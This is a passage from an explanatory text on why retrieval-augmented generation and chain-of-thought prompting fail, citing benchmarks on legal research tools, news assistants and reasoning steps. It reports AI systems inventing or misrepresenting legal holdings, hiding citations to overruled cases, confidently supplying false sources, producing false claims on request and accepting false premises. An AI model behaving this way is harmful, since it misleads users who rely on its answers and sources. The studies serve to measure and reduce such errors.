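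Refusals can also make a system look worse than its answers are. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested chatbots on false claims that favour China. Seven Chinese bots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western bots, mainly because the Chinese bots often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. These figures measure failures to debunk, not false answers, and they don't describe ordinary use because all the prompts were about false claims.

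Sources sometimes give different answers that are all correct. Many UK rules, for example, differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Full Fact found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the country as if they applied everywhere. Each chatbot could have drawn on an accurate government page, in which case removing false pages would not have helped. The chatbots needed to say where the rule applied ("if you live in Scotland") or ask where the user lived.

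Sources can also contradict each other, as when a false claim and its correction are both online. Counting pages is a poor way to decide between them because hundreds of sites may copy a claim that only one has checked. If experts disagree, the answer should report the disagreement, but a search that returns only a few passages may miss one side.

### Why a similar passage may not answer the question

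Even if the collection is accurate, current and complete, the retriever still has to find the right passage, which it does by similarity to the question. A forum post that asks the same question is a very close match but doesn't contain the answer. Training the retriever on questions paired with passages that answer them reduces this problem, but a similarity score still doesn't measure whether a rule is in force or applies to the person asking.

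*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy is almost equally similar to both versions, so their order in the search results is close to random. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, reports that ordinary RAG gave the superseded value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer. Yadav develops a competing product, so these figures may not be typical.

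The old version can also match the question far better than its replacement. Suppose a shop's handbook says "Customers have 30 days to return an item", and a later notice says "In section 4, replace 30 with 60". A customer asks, "How many days do customers have to return an item?" The old rule contains seven of the question's ten words, and the notice contains none. Word matching will rank the old rule first, and embeddings probably will too, because the notice doesn't mention returns. The model then answers "30 days", which is wrong even though the handbook passage supports it. The system has to retrieve both passages to answer correctly, because the notice alone doesn't show what the 60 refers to.

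Ranking newer passages higher doesn't reliably solve the problem of outdated sources, because the newest passage may be about something else. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) warns that sorting search results by when they entered the system can put less relevant passages first. The entry time can also be misleading, because a ten-year-old document uploaded this morning would count as new. A reranker has to consider both relevance and date, and the benchmark *FRESCO* (2026) tests this by including some passages that are current but don't contain enough to answer the question, and others that answer it fully with outdated facts.

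### What chunking can remove

Splitting documents into passages can also separate a claim from its qualification. This is harder to notice than the missing context in the earlier example of a chunk that begins "His debut novel", because the remaining text seems complete.

Suppose a health website has a page headed "Prescription charges in England", and one paragraph says that adults under 60 pay a fixed charge for each item. If the program splits the page by paragraph, the heading ends up in a different chunk. Someone in Cardiff asks what a prescription costs, and the retriever finds the paragraph because it closely matches the question. The model's answer includes a charge, but prescriptions are free in Wales. The page was accurate and the search found the right part of it, but without the heading, nothing in the paragraph showed that the charge applied only in England.

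Exceptions can disappear in the same way. One chunk might end with "Employees may carry over five days of leave" and the next might begin with "This does not apply in the first year." Engineers can let chunks overlap, attach the document's title and headings to each chunk, or retrieve neighbouring text as well. These measures help when the exception is nearby, but in law and medicine it is often in a separate document that the passage doesn't mention.

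### A limit on embeddings

Some retrieval failures have a mathematical cause. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved that a search using embeddings of a given length can return only some combinations of documents as top results, whatever the query.

In the simplest case, an embedding is a single number. Suppose documents A, B and C have embeddings 1, 2 and 3. The score is the query's number times the document's, so a positive query ranks them C, B, A and a negative one ranks them A, B, C. B always comes second, so no query can return A and C as the top two. With two or more numbers per embedding, a query may be able to return that pair, but in a large enough collection there will be other sets of documents that no query can return.

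The general proof works by counting how many different queries fit in the available space. Suppose a collection has *n* documents and the retriever must be able to return any *k* of them. All embeddings have length 1, and every document in the chosen set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, which leaves some room for noise.

1. Take two different sets. Some document A is only in the first, and some document B is only in the second.
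2. The query for the first set must score A above B by 2γ, and the query for the second must score B above A by 2γ.
3. Queries with nearly equal embeddings give nearly equal scores, so these two must be at least 2γ apart.
4. This holds for every pair of sets, so a ball of radius γ around each query's embedding overlaps none of the others. All the balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.

Comparing volumes in *d* dimensions, where *d* is how many numbers each embedding has, gives

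C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*. With γ = 0.1, a value Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, each extra dimension multiplies the maximum number of sets by 11. They calculate these minimum dimensions:

| Documents | Every pair | Every set of 100 | Every set of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 million | 14 | 521 | 4,257 |
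| 10 billion | 19 | 809 | 7,137 |

Most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096, so the limit matters for large sets but is very loose for pairs. Nobody needs to retrieve every possible set of 1,000 documents, since most such sets have nothing in common that a person would ask about. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that if each query has at most *k* relevant documents, the best guaranteed margin is achievable with a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to *k* log *n*. Going from a million documents to a billion multiplies log *n* by only 1.5, which helps explain why fairly short embeddings work on huge collections.

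### The LIMIT test

To test real embedding models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes apples?" Exactly two documents are relevant to each query. The relevant documents all come from a group of 46, which has 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair.

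A child could do this task with enough time, but the best embedding models' top 100 results contained less than about 20% of the relevant documents, a measure called recall at 100. In a small version with only 46 documents, the best model's top two results contained less than 60% of the relevant ones. Average recall can also overstate how well a system handles questions that need two documents. A retriever that always finds only one of the two has 50% recall but never supplies a complete answer.

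These failures don't show that models are reaching the theorem's limit, although *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) treats them as evidence for the theorem. Weller and colleagues adjusted the embeddings directly, without any language model, and found that 12 dimensions were enough for the small version. The models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, so suitable embeddings exist but the models fail to produce them.

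Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, show that this is common. They kept a collection's document embeddings fixed and calculated an embedding for each query that ranked the relevant documents as high as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, recall could reach at least 95%. With actual query encoders, the networks that turn questions into embeddings, recall rarely exceeded 50% and was often below 25%, even after extra training. On LIMIT, one encoder learned its training queries perfectly but had a recall of only 6.8% on new ones. The researchers acknowledge that their training method accounts for part of the gap, so better encoders may exist.

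Other kinds of retriever avoid the dimension limit, though they have weaknesses of their own:

- **Word matching** in effect gives every word in the vocabulary its own dimension. BM25 came close to a perfect score on LIMIT. But when Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the embedding models.
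- **Rerankers** don't rely on embeddings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly, but rerankers are too slow to search a large collection on their own.
- **Multi-vector methods** store an embedding for each token of a passage. They match every token of the question with its closest counterpart and add up the scores. After training on LIMIT, one such model reached a recall of 0.998 on new queries in Wikum and colleagues' test. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, prove that for some retrieval tasks a single embedding must be exponentially large, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size are enough.

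The theorem therefore applies to only one common retrieval design. An operator can avoid the limit it describes by combining these methods, but none of them guarantees that the right passage will rank first for a new question.

### What curation and better search can fix

A curated collection can deal with many false and outdated sources. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings* reports that VersionRAG, a system that tracks successive versions of each document, answered 90% of questions correctly on a test of versioned documents, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG. Yadav's product stores facts in a form such as "payment service, timeout, 30 seconds". When a newer entry gives the same item a different value, the program retires the old one, which brought the rate of outdated answers close to zero. But the program doesn't check whether the newer entry is right, so if someone types the wrong timeout,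 it retires the correct one.

News is harder to curate. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, asked three voice assistants to produce false claims as audio. ChatGPT Voice complied 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ never did. They conclude that access to accurate news sources can prevent such errors. It may, but the three products also differ in many other ways, including how readily they refuse. High-quality sources don't ensure accurate answers. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude had the best average source quality of the four chatbots compared, yet 41% of its responses contained at least one factual error, versus about 9% for ChatGPT.

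Curation also makes a collection smaller, so it covers fewer questions. A publisher that admits only pages its editors have checked will exclude many false claims, along with true ones that nobody has had time to check. The system must then abstain more often to stay accurate.

A better retriever finds answers that the collection holds but a weaker search would miss. It can't supply a fact the collection lacks, and when the collection is wrong, it retrieves the error more reliably. A perfect search of the 2016 copy of Wikipedia for Peru's president in 2018 would still have returned the wrong person.

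Any assurance these improvements give therefore depends on the collection being correct. Sometimes an operator can establish that it is. A shop decides its own returns policy, for example, so a current, complete copy is correct by definition, and one employee can keep it up to date. For medicine, history or yesterday's news, someone has to check the collection against facts that don't depend on it, and nobody can do that for the whole web.

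## When the answer departs from the passage

Even when the search returns a true and current passage, the model has to write only what the passage supports. When the passages don't contain the answer, it has to decline to answer. These are the third and fourth premises of the argument for retrieval, and both depend on the language model.

### Influence without constraint

Putting a passage into the prompt changes the model's input, but it doesn't prevent the model from writing something the passage doesn't support. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, and these probabilities also depend on the rest of the context and the model's parametric memory.

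Suppose a retrieved passage correctly states that a shop accepts returns for 60 days. The model's training text mentioned many shops with 30-day limits, so without the passage its raw score for "30" is 2 points higher than for "60". If the passage adds 4 points to "60", that answer ends up 2 points ahead. With only these two candidates, softmax gives "60" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, so the model still writes "30" about one time in eight.

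The customer's wording can make the wrong answer more likely. If the question is "Is it true that I only have 30 days?", that wording might add a point to "30", which lowers the probability of "60" to 73%. A second passage about a different shop with a 30-day limit might add another point and make the two answers equally likely. Real networks don't add up influences this neatly, but all these texts do affect the same scores. If "30" then scored even slightly higher than "60", a program that always took the most likely token would give the wrong answer every time.

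An operator can strictly constrain the output by setting the probability of some tokens to zero. For example, a program can force the model to copy its answer word for word from a passage. This prevents invented text but doesn't ensure that the model copies the right words. If the passage allows 60 days for returning clothes and 14 for electronics, the model can still answer "60" when asked about electronics.

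Parametric memory can also be right when it conflicts with a passage. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) asked three models about the national descent of a castrated Grand Vizier of the Ottoman Empire. GPT-4o mini gave the accepted answer, "Serb", from memory. It answered "Bosnian" when it also had retrieved passages, and declined to answer when it had to use only the passages.

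No fixed rule settles every such conflict correctly. A model that always follows the passage will repeat the passage's mistakes, as GPT-3.5 mostly did in the earlier test with planted errors, and retrieval doesn't help a model that always answers from memory.

### When the passages are sufficient

To find out whether the search or the model caused an error, researchers need to know whether the passages contained enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

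This test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can apply it to new questions. Labels from Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example in its instructions, matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. A passage can be sufficient and still be wrong. For example, a passage that gives the wrong birthplace is sufficient for a question about where someone was born.

The researchers then gave five models the 115 questions with their contexts. People had judged 63 of the contexts sufficient and 52 insufficient.

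| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Abstained, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

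Both premises failed some of the time for every model. Claude was the most accurate of the five with sufficient context, but when the context was insufficient, it gave a wrong answer more than twice as often as GPT-4o. The third premise may have held slightly more often than the table suggests, since a model could have accurately reported a false passage. The samples are also small (Claude's 3.2% is two questions), and newer models have replaced all five. The table is therefore better evidence that the two failures are separate than of how often either happens now.

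Retrieval also made models abstain less often. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to about 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, because a model should answer when the retrieved passages contain the answer. But passages that are related to the question and inadequate to answer it can also lead a model to respond.

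Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, because it would discard correct answers along with wrong ones. On three sets of questions, the leading models were right roughly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers came from what the models had learned in training, some from combining that with a partial passage, and some from guesses on yes-or-no questions.

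### What better retrieval leaves unfixed

Elchafei and colleagues argue that most errors come from how models use evidence, not from failed retrieval. They split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 general ones into sub-questions and had three models answer each one in three ways: from the passages alone, from the passages and memory together, and from memory alone. They labelled the evidence "overridden" if retrieval had found relevant text and the model failed when restricted to it but succeeded when it could use its memory. This happened for 28% of the medical sub-questions and 42% of the general ones, while retrieval failed for only 7% and 6%.

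The comparison probably understates retrieval failures. In the paper's example of overridden evidence, the question is which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game. The retrieved text closely matched the question, but the support score for the answer was zero. The models that could use memory correctly named Billy Vessels, and the one restricted to the passages declined to answer. The passages apparently didn't contain the answer, so declining was correct and the error was in retrieval. The models tested, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also small or old.

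Improving the search and counting the remaining errors gives clearer evidence. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a typical RAG system that got 832 of 3,108 questions about finance, law and medicine wrong. They defined 16 types of error and had a program assign each wrong answer to the stage that caused it: chunking, retrieval, reranking or generation. They then split the documents between sentences instead of at fixed lengths, and passed more chunks to the model.

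| Stage at fault | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

Better retrieval cut total errors by more than a third but did not reduce the number of generation errors overall. One likely reason is that the model now received the right passage for some questions that had previously failed without one, but then misread it. Misreading was by far the most common generation error both before the changes (178 cases) and after (164). Invented content rose from 34 cases to 53.

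In one of the misreadings, the model was asked what sentences two defendants had received. It gave one defendant's sentence correctly, but for the other it wrote only that he had 30 days to appeal. In another error, the documents contained no information about whether a company had raised money in December 2018, and the model answered that the company had not. The fourth premise fails here because missing evidence doesn't show that nothing happened.

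The split of errors between stages is less certain than the fall in total errors. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the program's labels for the stage at fault only 57.8% of the time. They attributed 93 of 377 errors to generation, compared with 122 under the program's labels.

### Summarising a supplied document

A test that asks a model to summarise one document involves no search. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software and tools for detecting hallucinations, runs a public leaderboard based on such a test. Vectara gives each model more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and tells it to use only the information in the passage and not to infer anything. The model can reply that it cannot summarise the text.

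A program then scores each summary for consistency with the article, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. When the current version of the leaderboard launched in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

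These rates measure whether the source supports a summary, not whether the summary is true. This may partly explain why stronger models did worse, since they have more knowledge of their own to add. The rates also count a summary as a failure even if only one phrase is unsupported, and they depend on the company's own detector. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the third premise, because each model had the full source and an explicit instruction to stay within it, and the best one still failed on about one summary in thirty by this measure.

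### The legal research tools

Lawyers need answers that are correct and properly sourced, and the two largest American legal research companies sell RAG systems for this purpose. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 without retrieval.

The researchers wrote or selected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions after seeing which ones the tools failed. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit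 theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They marked an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support a key claim. This standard for sources was stricter than grounding alone, because an answer also failed if it accurately reported a case that did not apply. The graders counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lacked citations for key claims. A second grader checked 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85% of them.

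| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which did so on 43% of the questions. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mostly because it often gave incomplete answers. Among the rest, almost half were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, and longer answers have more room for errors.

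Because the tools show which documents they retrieved, the researchers could suggest causes for the hallucinated answers, though an answer could have more than one. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

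Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant. The tool reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held on one point in *Robers v. United States*. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which no state court can do. In another answer, it described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

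Inapplicable authority contributed to 23% to 38% of hallucinated answers, depending on the tool. Ask Practical Law AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the reversal, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

The tools were more accurate on the test's false-premise questions than on any other category, and agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to at most 6% of any tool's hallucinated answers. Ask Practical Law AI did make this error in an early trial, when it accepted the premise of "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell*?" Ginsburg had joined the majority in that case, which legalised same-sex marriage.

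The companies had promised much more than these results show. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) notes that the executive meant invented cases and statutes. By that definition both claims could be close to true, because most of the errors above involve real documents. But a lawyer who relies on the opposite of what a real case decided is no better off than one who relies on an invented case.

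Both companies objected to the study. Thomson Reuters said the first version had tested the wrong product, since Ask Practical Law AI is not meant for researching case law. The criticism was fair, but the company had turned down three requests for access to its Westlaw tool. When the researchers were able to test the Westlaw tool, it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. In a statement reposted by Practice Source, Thomson Reuters also reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests, which it said reflected how customers use the tool. Both results could be accurate, because Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and did not claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use.

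LexisNexis objected to the broad definition of hallucination and told LawNext that an upgrade in late April 2024 had addressed many of the problems. All the tests took place between March and May 2024, so the figures don't describe either company's current products. But they show that curated legal databases and paid engineering teams had not made the third premise true.

### What a citation establishes

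A citation can have a working link and lead to a page on the right subject without supporting the sentence it is attached to. Lexis+ AI, for instance, described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, a real case that discusses the law, but didn't mention that the court struck the law down. A reader who checked only the link and the topic would have missed the omission. The benchmark HalluHard scores missing references and unsupported content separately for this reason.

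A missing citation can also hide a problem. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the sentence first and then suppressed citations to cases marked as bad law. If so, the filter left the unreliable claim in place and removed the citation that readers could have used to check it.

General search tools have trouble even identifying sources. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original article. Overall, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200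 links, 154 led to error pages. Few people use these tools to trace quotations, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary questions, but in this test the tools readily supplied a source instead of declining to answer.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested more typical use later that year. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, while major accuracy problems affected 20%, so some answers had sourcing problems but no major accuracy problems. The companies have since replaced the models used in both tests.

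### Remedies and the errors they leave

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use only the passages. Vectara's instructions do this, and its reported error rates are the errors that occurred anyway. The instruction also makes a system less useful when the passages lack the needed information. On the harder medical questions, Elchafei and colleagues scored Gemini 2.0 Flash at 0.18 when it could use only the passages, 0.34 from memory alone and 0.36 when it could combine the two. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so an honest "no answer" scores as poorly as a false one. The lower score therefore shows that answers were lost, but not necessarily that the model made more errors.

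Training a model to abstain can make it abstain less. Joren and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that lacked sufficient context. On a test of questions that require several facts, its abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. The model seems to have learned to give short answers more than to recognise when it had no answer. Later models from large companies abstain more, so training can work, but adding examples of abstention isn't enough by itself.

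A separate program can instead decide whether to give the model's answer. The same researchers combined a sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence, and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10 percentage points, though in one case it made no difference. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce errors, but this also withholds more answers, and some confident errors will still pass.

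If an answer must quote its source, a program can check exactly whether the quoted words appear in the document. This catches invented quotations but not misused ones. For example, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had "recognized participants' full intellectual property protection" for things they made in the online game Second Life. Those words are in the decision, apart from the verb's tense, but the court was describing an announcement by the game's owner, the defendant. An exact quotation would have passed the check and still misled the reader about who had said it.

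In a more detailed check, a program splits the answer into separate statements, and a second model estimates whether the passages support each one. Elchafei and colleagues score support as the probability that a passage implies the statement minus the probability that it contradicts it. A score near 1 means strong support, a score near −1 means contradiction, and a score near zero usually means that the passage neither supports nor contradicts the statement.

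Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a 2% chance of being unsupported. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is unsupported is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A checker that catches nine out of ten unsupported claims reduces this to about 2%. But if it also wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, it will flag at least one claim in about 40% of fully supported answers. The 2% figure also assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the generating model's. A passage that led the generating model to make an error may well lead the checker to make one too, especially if the two models are similar.

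Checkers make mistakes even when they can compare an answer with the correct one, which a checker in a live system cannot do. Leung and colleagues used a program that made this comparison to find wrong answers. When people reviewed 406 answers it had marked wrong, they confirmed 377, so about 7% were false alarms.

Once a checker flags a claim, the system can delete it or rewrite it. Rewriting keeps more of the answer, but the new sentence comes from a language model and needs checking too. Deleting adds no new text but can change the meaning of what is left. If an answer reads "Adults can take this drug. Pregnant women should not", and the checker wrongly flags the second sentence, deleting it removes the warning and leaves dangerous advice. Under certain conditions, statistical methods can set the threshold for deletion so that errors stay below a chosen rate. But none of these checks catches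 an error already in the passage.

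## How chain-of-thought prompting works

Unlike retrieval, which adds outside text to the model's context, chain-of-thought prompting adds text that the model writes itself, so it brings in no new facts. It can still raise accuracy a great deal, because a model often gets a question wrong when it answers in one step but right when it works in several short steps.

### The 2022 experiments

The idea of having a model write out steps predates the term "chain-of-thought prompting". *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites an earlier method, the scratchpad, that raised a model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a large model could write out steps for many kinds of problem without extra training.

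People already prompted models by putting a few example questions with their answers before the new question. Wei and colleagues at Google wrote eight examples of simple arithmetic problems and added a short worked solution before each answer. In their best-known illustration, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in the prompt gave only the answer. When the example also showed the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

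The main test was GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps to solve. These are the percentages of its 1,319 test problems that some of the models solved:

| Model | Weights | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
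| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 |

Chain-of-thought prompting more than tripled the scores of the largest PaLM model and of Codex, but even Codex got more than a third of the problems wrong. The small models did worse with it than without it. Wei and colleagues found that these models wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense and often did not reach a final answer.

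Steps also gave no benefit on problems that need only one operation. On a set of these, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% both ways and GPT-3 fell from 90.9% to 88.8%. On multi-step problems from the same collection, PaLM rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. (Later studies have measured the effect across many more types of task.)

The wording of the examples also affected accuracy. LaMDA's score on GSM8K ranged from 11.1% to 17.6% depending on who wrote the solutions and in what style, though every version beat the 6.5% it scored without reasoning steps. For the task of reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers couldn't write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

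### Why the steps help

Adding worked solutions to a prompt changes several things at once, so Wei and colleagues tested three other explanations for the gain. The scores below are for the largest LaMDA model on GSM8K, where it scored 14.3% with chain-of-thought prompting and 6.5% with ordinary prompting.

Writing an equation alone does not explain the gain on these problems, since the model scored 5.4% when the examples contained an equation and no words. It did help on simpler sets, where the equation is easy to read off the question. One GSM8K-style problem says that Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25% more in the second 20, and asks for his total. The model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6. It took 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and it also miscalculated, because the equation equals 9. That happens to be the right total, and the model reached it by correct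 reasoning when it wrote the steps in words.

Another possibility is that a longer output helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers. When prompted to write a row of dots as long as the equation would have been, the model scored 6.4%. Extra tokens alone therefore didn't help this model, although it had never been trained to use dots.

Finally, it seems that the answer has to come after the steps and draw on them. The model scored 6.1% when the steps came after the answer. If the worked solutions only reminded the model of relevant knowledge, they should have helped in that order too.

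### What was in the chains

Wei and colleagues read 100 of LaMDA's chains of thought for GSM8K problems. Of the 50 with correct answers, 48 had sound reasoning and 2 reached the right number by coincidence (an appendix counts only one). In one such case, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go to eat, and the question is how many remain. The model calculated that each group had 12 penguins and answered 12 without subtracting the two groups from 36.

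Of 50 chains of thought that led to wrong answers, 46% were nearly right. Some contained only a miscalculation, such as 3 × 25 × 8 = 300. Others had one wrong number in an equation or left out one step. The remaining 54% had major errors in understanding or coherence.

The 50 chains, 48 of them sound, came from problems LaMDA answered correctly. It got only 14.3% of the problems right, so only about one in seven of all its chains were sound. The right number is also hard to reach by accident, and Wei and colleagues warn that lucky answers are much more likely on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. They list among the method's limitations that "there is no guarantee of correct reasoning paths".

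### A sum over chains

Each step the model writes becomes input for the next. Once "23 − 20 = 3" is in the context, the model only has to add 6 to 3, which is much easier than solving the whole problem at once.

For a model that writes a chain *r* before its answer *a* to a question *q*, the probability of an answer is

p(a|q) = Σ p(r|q) p(a|q,r)

where the sum (Σ) runs over every chain the model could write. Suppose that 70% of the chains for the apples problem start with the right subtraction, and that the model then answers 9 with probability 0.95. The other 30% start by misreading the question, and from there it answers 9 with probability 0.05. The probability of a correct answer is

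0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68.

This formula has the same form as the one for the 2020 retrieval system, with chains in place of passages. That system summed over a handful of passages, but there are too many possible chains to sum over, so an ordinary run samples one and gives the answer that follows it. In this example, a run that starts with the misreading will nearly always give a wrong answer. The formula also weights each chain by its probability, regardless of whether its reasoning is valid, just as the retrieval formula doesn't account for whether a passage is true. Any mistake in the sampled chain stays in the context, where later steps can build on it.

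### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Steps also help for a mathematical reason. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a problem takes a thousand operations, each depending on the result of the one before, a network with a hundred layers may be unable to do them all in one pass. Writing a token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so the next pass can continue from it. A row of dots carries no result back, which fits the poor score in the experiment with dots.

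*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* points to a sign of this bottleneck. When OpenAI's programming model Codex had to write code that chained simple operations on text, each additional operation cut its success rate by a factor of two to three.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer could compute with different numbers of steps. They consider yes-or-no problems whose input can have any length *n*, and let the number of steps grow with *n*. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey this and later work. The main results are:

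| Number of steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a finite automaton can, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| Any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that a circuit of reasonable size can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. P is the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which covers most practical algorithms. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and moves among a fixed set of states.

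Tracking five different balls under five cups is a job for such a machine. The input is a list of swaps, and the state is the current arrangement, of which there are 120. Complexity theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. With steps it is easy:

1. The transformer reads the list of swaps and writes the starting arrangement.
2. To write each further arrangement, it looks up the last one it wrote and the next swap in the list.
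3. There are 10 possible swaps, so there are only 1,200 combinations of arrangement and swap. A small network can store the result of each.
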